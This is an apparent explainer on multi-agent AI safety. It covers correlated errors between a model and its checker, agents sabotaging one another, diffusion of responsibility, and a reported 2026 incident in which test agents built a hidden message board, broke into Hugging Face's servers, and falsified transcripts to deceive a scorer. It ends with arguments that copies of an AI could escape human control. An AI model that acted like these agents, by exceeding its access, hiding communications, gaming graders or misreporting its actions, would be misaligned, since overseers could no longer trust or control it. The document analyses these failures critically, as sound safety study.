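A common safeguard is to have one instance check another's work. Suppose the first makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks, and the checker overlooks 5% of serious mistakes. If their errors are independent, one task in 2,000 has a serious mistake that goes unnoticed. But if both run on the same model, a gap in knowledge that causes a mistake may also prevent the checker from seeing it. If the checker overlooks half of the first instance's serious mistakes, one task in 200 has a serious mistake that goes unnoticed.

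As with voting, adding more copies doesn't help against a shared mistake, though a copy can still catch a chance slip.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement on wrong answers was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which a company is most likely to choose as checkers.

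Gradient Institute therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a possible warning, and combining AI checkers with human review and fixed rules. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, preferably from a different family. Anthropic also says in its April report that context-dependent misalignment has an advantage, because well-behaved instances can help supervise the others, but only if the instances fail independently.

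### Three agents with incompatible orders

Instances that never interact can still fail together. When they do interact, the group can also do things its members would not have done alone. Anderson mentions a proof that agents which each accept correction by people can form a group that does not. Attackers have exploited a related weakness. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude split the work into innocent-looking pieces and gave these to other Claude agents, so that no agent saw enough of the plan to refuse.

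In that campaign, people organised the agents for a harmful purpose. In a further experiment, Anthropic gave three instances of one model an ordinary task, which was to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The instances worked on a shared machine for four hours, and they started with no indication that the others existed.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and stopping the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some of this code could copy itself. One agent running Claude Opus 4.8 named its script after a routine system monitor to avoid detection.

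Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the conflict did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, agents worked out that the others had different instructions, removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a person to decide.

The 98% overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it measures only the final outcome. In some of those runs, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access. Anthropic concludes that the more capable models were not strictly better at avoiding conflict and could take forceful action more quickly.

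In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce by agreeing to hold a speed contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, proposed measures that would seem neutral but favour its own side, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. This was better than sabotage, but the agents had made a decision that was up to their users.

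### The size of the group

A group can also drift away from its members' preferences without any conflict. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025, final version August 2026). A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds and doesn't know that it belongs to a group. After enough rounds, the whole group usually settles on one word.

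The researchers compared the first choice an agent made, when its memory was empty, with the choice the group reached over many runs. Groups often strengthened a preference the agents already had. Some groups of neutral agents reliably favoured one word, and others settled on the word their members had initially avoided. Individual agents running four models had almost the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups running Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

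This can happen because an agent's first choice and its later choices have different causes. Once a few rounds are in its memory, the model responds to that record, and its response to a mixed record may lean the other way. In a small group, a lucky early run for one word can fill everyone's memory and decide the result. In a very large group luck averages out, and the researchers can calculate what happens from

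dx<sub>k</sub>/dt = −x<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>i</sub> x<sub>j</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(i, j)

Here x<sub>k</sub> is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P<sub>k</sub>(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting one with memory j. The first term counts agents leaving state k and the second counts those entering it. The equation uses only the model's typical responses, so chance no longer affects the result.

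The group size at which this happens varied widely. For one pair of words, two Llama agents were enough to make the outcome certain, while for another, groups running Qwen remained unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. With the words "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal. In Quadir's announcement for the university, the senior researcher, Andrea Baronchelli, advises testing a range of group sizes instead of just one.

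These results show a mechanism, which is not in itself a danger. In the study, "misalignment" means a gap between what the agents prefer and what the group chooses, not a departure from human values. The models are old, and the researchers simulated the large groups using probabilities they had recorded from each model. But the mechanism requires only that agents respond to what others have done. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) also attributes misalignment in groups to this kind of social influence.

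### When safety is nobody's job

Each member of a team can do its own job properly and still leave a danger for another member to deal with. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager, which divided up the work, and eight programmers. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average would be at least $1,445.

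A second task was to write a program that recommends news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly false. The table shows how much worse the teams did on safety, measured by the share of sepsis patients treated and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation:

| Model | Sepsis: team's shortfall | News: team's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
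| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest shortfall on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted either shortfall from tests of a single agent, or from the shortfall on the other task.

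Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents that noticed the problem sometimes ignored it, explained it away or said another agent should deal with it. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap was 4 points, so these behaviours account for 84% of the original gap.

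On the news task, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the shortfall, a figure that could be due to chance, so something else must explain most of it. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so even the sepsis figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Sepsis teams still scored below a single agent when agents reviewed each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and when all eight programmers were told that each was personally responsible. Two changes worked better together: making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a document of safety requirements. This combination raised the sepsis score by 32 points on average, which put the teams above single agents. On the news task, it made up about two thirds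 of the shortfall, while a lead without the document had no clear effect.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents on a sepsis team have a common task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people and have to share something. Using five models and 77 scenarios, it compares a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each person has their own agent.

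In one set of scenarios, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all of their jobs. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 64% and 32%. Many agents did nothing, and this was more common in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. Agents running the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without their agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

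In other scenarios, agents placed a group order for several people, one of whom had made a particular request. Some requests concerned health, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message was in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply run again.

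Some of these failures come more from bad engineering than from bad judgement, and they had simple remedies. At a simulated clinic, clearer instructions about urgent appointments raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In the computing budget task, a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of 16.

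### How much do artificial experiments prove?

The researchers set goals that nobody could meet, gave agents contradictory orders and made resources scarce. A sceptic could say that this built the failures into the experiments, and it is a good reason not to treat the figures as forecasts. A company that gives its agents clear priorities will probably see gaps smaller than 59 points, and agents with varied histories will probably coincide less often than 18 times in 30.

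The objection that the goals were impossible to meet together is weaker against comparisons between groups and single agents. In the sepsis task, a single agent had the same conflicting goals as the group and still caught more cases, so the conflict can't explain the difference. Scarce budgets and conflicting instructions are also common in real organisations, and Anthropic based its experiment with the three programming languages on behaviour it had seen in actual use.

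Better models may not remove the problem. The newest models in Anthropic's experiment were much more likely than older ones to end a conflict peacefully, but the shortfalls in the sepsis and news tasks did not shrink steadily with newer models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so these results may not hold for other models.

The evidence for naming a safety lead is stronger, at least when the lead also has written requirements to work from. Naming a lead makes one agent responsible for looking at the whole system. But in these experiments the lead ran on the same model as its teammates, so if they overlook a danger because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, the lead may well overlook it too.

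## The 2026 Hugging Face attack: isolated agents that built a shared memory

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and meant to keep them from contacting each other. About 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board they built inside ordinary software, and about 700 joined the attack.

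Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the METR report.

### Notes in a package repository

Agents that write software often need to install packages of code. Many of OpenAI's research agents fetched theirs from Artifactory, a repository program that the company ran on its own servers. The agents shared one login, so each could see the files that the others saved there.

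On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. According to OpenAI, it reasoned that another agent might have the file, and it saved a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and started adding their own. OpenAI had given them the login for installing packages, so they didn't have to break into anything.

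By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. A month later, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and a security alert on June 27 led staff to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Investigators found the break-in only after the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI took the repository offline, fixed the vulnerability and started a fresh copy on July 6, which erased all the messages.

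These repairs dealt with the break-in but not with the agents' ability to leave notes. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not yet realise that there was a message board, or why it mattered. The new copy of Artifactory still had places where one agent could write and another could read.

### The board returns

OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7. One was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to obtain a hidden string of characters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the given weakness offered no way to reach the string.

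An agent with one of these impossible tasks noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents could see the folder names. Late on July 8, the agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a smaller message board by a different method about five hours earlier, so the idea did not depend on one unusual agent.

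Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to calculate the answer to any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted these answers and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They spent the following days trying to deceive this scoring model, although as far as METR could establish, OpenAI's version of the test did not have one.

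### The attack and its discovery

On July 9, PHASEONE10841 found that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of earlier attempts at similar tasks, and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next day another agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them. Early on July 11 the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

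According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

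OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led staff back to ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

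### How the board worked as a memory

The board was a shared memory in the sense used here, because it lay outside the model's weights and many instances could read it and write to it. Agents wrote each short message as the name of a folder. To share a file, an agent cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces, stored each as a name, and relied on other agents to run a script that put the pieces back together. Messages began with "zz" so that they appeared first in the agents' usual tool, which listed names in reverse alphabetical order.

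The board's most important use was probably passing work from one agent to another. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name. The founder compressed its research notes into a file and posted them. After reading them, PHASEONE[big] reasoned that it could skip inspecting a piece of source code because the founder had reported that this was already done.

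PHASEONE[big] then began organising other agents' work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts to others. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had received work that started with PHASEONE[big].

In the handover, the founder also mistakenly told its successor that the scorer was strict about how an agent obtained its answer. Most of what PHASEONE[big] organised was an attempt to get round this supposed rule. Agents could have made the same mistake separately by reading the same paper, but through the board they based a joint research programme on it.

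The board also preserved information that agents lost. The agents' containers sometimes crashed and restarted, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state and deleted the recent part of its transcript, but its posts remained on the board. METR found an agent that mentioned in its reasoning seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. Some agents apparently began storing backups of their notes on the board for this reason.

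As with other kinds of memory, the board became harder to use as it grew. By the evening of July 9, just listing the top-level messages meant reading 14 megabytes of text. Two agents separately thought of a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for one agent. The first mailbox never received any messages, but the second did, and the design spread.

Another problem was that anyone could post under any name. On July 13 an agent mixed up two names and posted under the wrong one, which set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. Signatures could also make memory poisoning harder, but they worked only if agents checked them, and METR found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking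 the signature.

On July 19, after the attack had ended, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. The activity on OpenAI's own systems that day finally set off the alarm.

People could have read most of the messages, which were in abbreviated English. METR could follow many of them once it had the surrounding context, but nobody at OpenAI was reading them at the time.

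### What the model may have learned from the earlier board

Erasing the old board on July 6 removed its text, but the agents may have kept something from it in their weights. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using the old board, and the training goals included persistence and collaboration with other agents.

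OpenAI thinks the habit of leaving notes developed in stages. The company trained its models with an official tool for working with subagents, and cooperating through it helped them earn rewards. In rare cases, agents without the tool wrote notes into shared systems, often as an external memory for themselves. Other agents found the notes, inferred that more agents were present and used the same system to cooperate. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

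To check, OpenAI reviewed agents' written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level over the run, but more serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, became much more common.

If this account is right, the model carried experience from one agent to the next in two ways, through the message board and through a tendency to look for such boards and build one where none exists. An operator can delete a board in an afternoon, but every copy of the model will have the tendency until further training removes it.

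The evidence for the training route is only suggestive. The timing fits, but OpenAI says only that the earlier experience likely made the idea more evident to the agents. Neither account reports a direct test, which would compare this model with one trained in the same way but without access to a board. The founding agent seems to have worked the idea out step by step. It noticed other agents using the same repository, considered that they might have related tasks, and concluded that folder names could carry messages. A model with no relevant training might have done the same.

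### Which agents took part

Impossible tasks were the main reason agents went looking for help. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so the difference in likelihood was

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

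Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, in some cases far more than its products offer. This makes sense, because an agent allowed little reasoning reaches its limit before it has exhausted the legitimate approaches and started exploring its surroundings.

Most agents never used the board. Even if OpenAI ran only 20,000 of them, about the fewest that "tens of thousands" could mean, just 6% took part. But a single agent could start a board, and each message made it easier for other agents to find.

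Agents already on the board behaved much more uniformly. METR looked at 533 that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% joined it, a correlated failure that spread through messages.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's analysis suggests that more of them wanted to know how the scorer worked, since they could already calculate the answers. METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap because records of other attempts might also show how the scorer worked.

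Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another, already involved in the attack, vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account. Such cases were rare. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a person what was going on, and none of them did.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

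METR believes the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. The best evidence comes from experiments in which an agent risked its own task to learn something for the others.

In one set of experiments, agents tried to observe the scorer. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see what happened next. With the board, it could leave a script running that would post a message when the scorer looked for the answer. The first attempts produced many false alarms. On July 11, an agent with help from several others managed to send back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agent gained nothing from this because its run was already over.

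In another experiment, an agent agreed to try to force its own container to restart, and announced the test on the board. It never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the attempt, so a lone agent would have learned nothing from the failure. But within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings that the result was permanent and that nobody should repeat it.

PHASEONE[big] organised some of this work by appointing recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. Many volunteers had little to lose, because agents that had already seen their calculated answers assumed that the scorer would fail them anyway. Recruiters used this as an argument. Others were less willing. The agent that first proposed leaving scripts for the scorer estimated the risk to its own task, judged it too high and deleted its script minutes before submitting.

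Agents built on each other's results as they learned to falsify transcripts. On July 9 an agent found a way to add false text to the recorded output of a command, and it posted code that others could use. At least 30 agents had falsified a record in some way by the end of the day, but the real output still appeared beside the false text. On July 11 a second agent learned how to hide the real output, and a few hours later a third found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another.

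METR found such falsified records in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, and all of the falsifications were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or runs.

It is less clear that the attack itself needed a group. The same agent found the credentials and made the first intrusion, so one capable agent might have got quite far alone. But the original request for a login came from the board, which also spread each discovery to hundreds of other agents and let them divide up the work that followed.

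Coordination also caused problems. Agents complained about duplicated work and overwrote each other's files. One proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. In the experiments with teams of 100 described earlier, agents moved towards a single approach because they copied each other, and something similar may have happened here. At its peak, the attack accounted for most of the activity on the board, but METR saw no sign that it produced anything useful for deceiving the scorer.

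The agents never found a general way to get past the scorer during the period METR studied. OpenAI, however, writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives", without listing them. It may mean the intermediate aims of the intrusion, such as gaining access and moving between machines, which the agents did achieve. METR also notes that nobody ran a comparison to show how much the coordination helped. For some projects, coordination may have been mainly a distraction.

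### How reliable the figures are

The main figures rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | A text search for the board's address matched 1,196 transcripts |
| They posted more than 70,000 messages and files | Software sorted a copy of the board's 1.2 million entries, most of which were pieces of files |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI model read the transcripts and labelled them |
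| The transcripts cover a little over 90% of the board's activity | An AI model traced 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them |

The first two findings are the most reliable because they depend mostly on simple searches. Findings about motives and who led whom depend much more on the AI model's judgement.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had little choice but to have a model analyse them. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, and the computing cost about $400,000. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. At one stage it overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They found no case of it lying to them, but are not confident that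 they would have noticed.

OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost everything METR read dates from July 7 or later. The inquiry therefore excluded the first notes in May, the model's training, and the break-in of July 19. OpenAI had cut off access to the research model, even for its own researchers, so METR couldn't run it to test how it would behave under other conditions.

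OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text. METR states that, except where noted, these removals hid nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its desire for companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting decisions.

The inquiry improved greatly as OpenAI gave it more data. The transcripts available during the first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not confirm that agents had falsified some of their own records until the third visit, after receiving a nearly complete set of transcripts.

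### A rare accident or part of a pattern

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a very persistent model, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also stresses that the tests ran without the safeguards in its products. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software supplied to customers reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested.

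These results are good evidence that the same models would behave much better in an ordinary product. They are less reassuring about research tests, where developers switch off safeguards on purpose to see what a model can do. OpenAI accepts that it missed early signals and has since changed its research systems and its monitoring.

The word "rare" also fits the attack better than it fits the agents' note-sharing. No previous attack had involved 700 agents, but agents had been leaving notes for each other since May and had built several boards by different methods. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had shown a general tendency to create unauthorised boards over that period. After OpenAI erased one board, agents built two more within days.

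METR agrees that the impossible tasks contributed. It takes no position on whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, because that question was outside its remit. It emphasises how ambitious and well organised the agents' projects became.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal assessment, judging the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra based this on the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to deceive. The judgment is an informed impression rather than a measurement, and there are reasons to discount it. The agents wanted to pass a test, and they made little effort to hide from people. Cotra answers that they could easily have hidden if the obstacle had been people instead of an automated scorer.

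A smaller case suggests that the tendency extends beyond OpenAI's models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and some agents took unsanctioned actions online between July 25 and 28. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

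iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* identifies the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5. It reports that the agent deliberately published the login to its own GitHub account so that agents in other runs could use it.

The two cases share some causes. In some of the British runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable by permitted means, as some ExploitGym tasks really were. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. But agents took unsanctioned actions even in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't fully explain the behaviour. AISI warns that it saw only a few such events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

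The institute had given the agents in the British test internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. Their shared memory was on a public website, so it would have survived even if the institute had wiped its own machines after every run. The institute needed GitHub's help to remove what the agent had left behind.

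## The argument that shared memory and many copies lead to loss of control

The agents in the July attack were trying to pass a test, and their shared memory was a list of folder names. Some researchers have long argued that an AI with a better memory and more copies could do far worse and permanently escape human control. A well-known recent version of this argument is a thought experiment in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which calls for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

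### The story of Sable

In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which has a long-term memory somewhat like a person's and performs better the more machines it runs on. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is less like 200,000 people talking than like "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". The passage appears in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains how a video channel changed the story for its own film.

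Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for 16 hours and gives it hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons mostly in vectors (lists of 16,384 numbers) instead of English. As its thoughts about how to think accumulate, its reasoning drifts into concepts that Galvanic's safeguards can't recognise, and an alarm that should go off does not. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. It also knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, and it repeats certain thoughts so that the training will strengthen them.

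Copies of Sable later escape to rented computers and tamper with the smaller models that Galvanic makes from it. The copies cause a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for cures. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, and everyone dies.

### Checking the arithmetic

Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable a speed of 100 vectors a second on each chip:

100 × 200,000 × 16 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors

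At 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day, a person thinks 192,000 words a day, or about 70 million a year. A trillion words would take about 14,300 years, which matches the book's "fourteen thousand". The unrounded total would take about 16,400 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but the total is less remarkable than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 generated 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 12.7 trillion in 16 hours, which is 11 times Sable's total. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a vector may hold more meaning than a word. The more important difference is that GPT-5 generated its tokens in a huge number of separate conversations, while Sable combines all of its thinking into one effort.

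The nearest real technique described above, which runs parallel streams inside one model, gives much smaller gains. Eight streams were worth about 1.8 times as many weights, and the benefit grew with the logarithm of the number of streams. If that pattern continued all the way to 200,000 streams, far beyond anything the researchers tested, the result would be

1 + 0.8 × (ln 200,000 ÷ ln 8) ≈ 5.7

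or the equivalent of a model not quite six times as large.

Sable's method is supposed to be new, so the old figures don't rule it out. But critics object that the story depends too heavily on this invented method, which turns a safe AI into a dangerous one in a single run. A real company would probably find a poor version of the method first and try it on fewer chips, so it would have some idea of what to expect. Defenders answer that progress is often uneven, and that companies do scale up new methods by large factors. A sudden jump is therefore possible, but one that nobody sees coming still seems less likely than the story suggests.

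### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described most parts of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "collective superintelligence" to mean a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current mind or organisation across many very general fields. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to that part of the book, such a system is best at tasks that can be divided into parts, and improves when it gains members or becomes better organised.

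AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds. People could copy a digital mind until the available hardware was full, and each copy would start with everything the original knew. A billion copies could synchronise their databases so that each knew what all the others had learned in the past hour.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes a way to share knowledge through the weights instead. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises a talk in which Hinton compared digital computers with analogue ones that would exploit the quirks of their own circuits. What an analogue machine learned would die with its hardware, unless a younger machine slowly learned to imitate its outputs. Digital copies run exactly the same model, so they can study different data and then average the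 changes to their weights. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, imagines thousands of identical agents doing this with thousands of datasets. If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the change that copy i would make to the shared weights θ, then N copies all adopt

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + (Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits. After a day, the list of top-level messages on the July agents' board was 14 megabytes, about 9,000 times smaller. These figures measure capacity, though, and most of a trillion bits may be of little use.

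In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies a developer could run with the computing power it had used for training. Suppose training a human-level AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, and running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> a second. Then

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 317 million years

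so the same computing power could run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Both inputs are rough assumptions about a future system.

Karnofsky concluded that AI could defeat people without being smarter than them, because it could outnumber them. He assumed that the copies would be working together to defeat people, and deliberately left aside why they would.

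### The argument in four premises

Together, these ideas make up the following argument:

1. Copies of an AI can pool what they learn.
2. Pooling makes the group much more capable than a single copy.
3. The copies act on a common goal that people do not want.
4. People fail to notice or stop them in time.

If all four premises are true of the same system, people could lose control of it. It matters that they are true of the same system because a feature that supports one premise can weaken another. For example, readable notes let copies pool what they learn, but people can inspect those notes too.

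### Can copies pool what they learn?

Averaging works well for lessons that many copies learn, but it can lose a discovery that only one makes, a weakness that Hinton's description leaves out. Suppose one copy in a thousand learns that a certain server needs port 5433, and the other 999 have no reason to change. The average contains only a thousandth of that copy's change, which may be too little to affect what any copy does. A developer could give the rare discovery more weight, but someone would first have to notice that it was important.

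Written notes don't have this problem, because one copy's note can reach every other copy intact. But each copy has to find and read the note, and repeated rewriting can corrupt it. Bostrom adds that minds can exchange memories directly only if they store them in the same format. Copies of one model do, but unrelated AIs may not.

These limits affect the speed and quality of pooling, but the premise requires only that some of it happens. The July agents pooled information using folder names. Developers already combine weight updates from many chips when they train a model, so Hinton's method is not speculative as a way of training. Running it continuously while a model is in use is still speculative, and the leading assistants are not known to do this.

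### Does pooling make the group much more capable?

A group can do many things at once, but some steps have to wait for others. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, applies Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel on n processors, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

With f = 0.99, Sable's 200,000 chips would finish the task at most 100 times faster than one chip. With f = 0.95, the limit is 20 times.

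Sotala also gives the usual answer to this, that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems. The sequential part may stay the same size while the parallel part grows. A mind with more parallel power might not think faster, but it could follow more lines of thought and consider more in each decision.

The history of science offers a more concrete objection. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* estimated that the number of scientists grew at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, while the number of significant advances per scientist fell by about the same factor. If so, the extra scientists added almost nothing to the total. Others replied that earlier scientists had already solved the easy problems. A researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments needed little more than a flake and a few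 wires, while later ones required several perfectly clean layers stacked in exact positions.

The reply convincingly explains the past, but it does little to support the premise, because a population of AI copies would also run out of easy problems.

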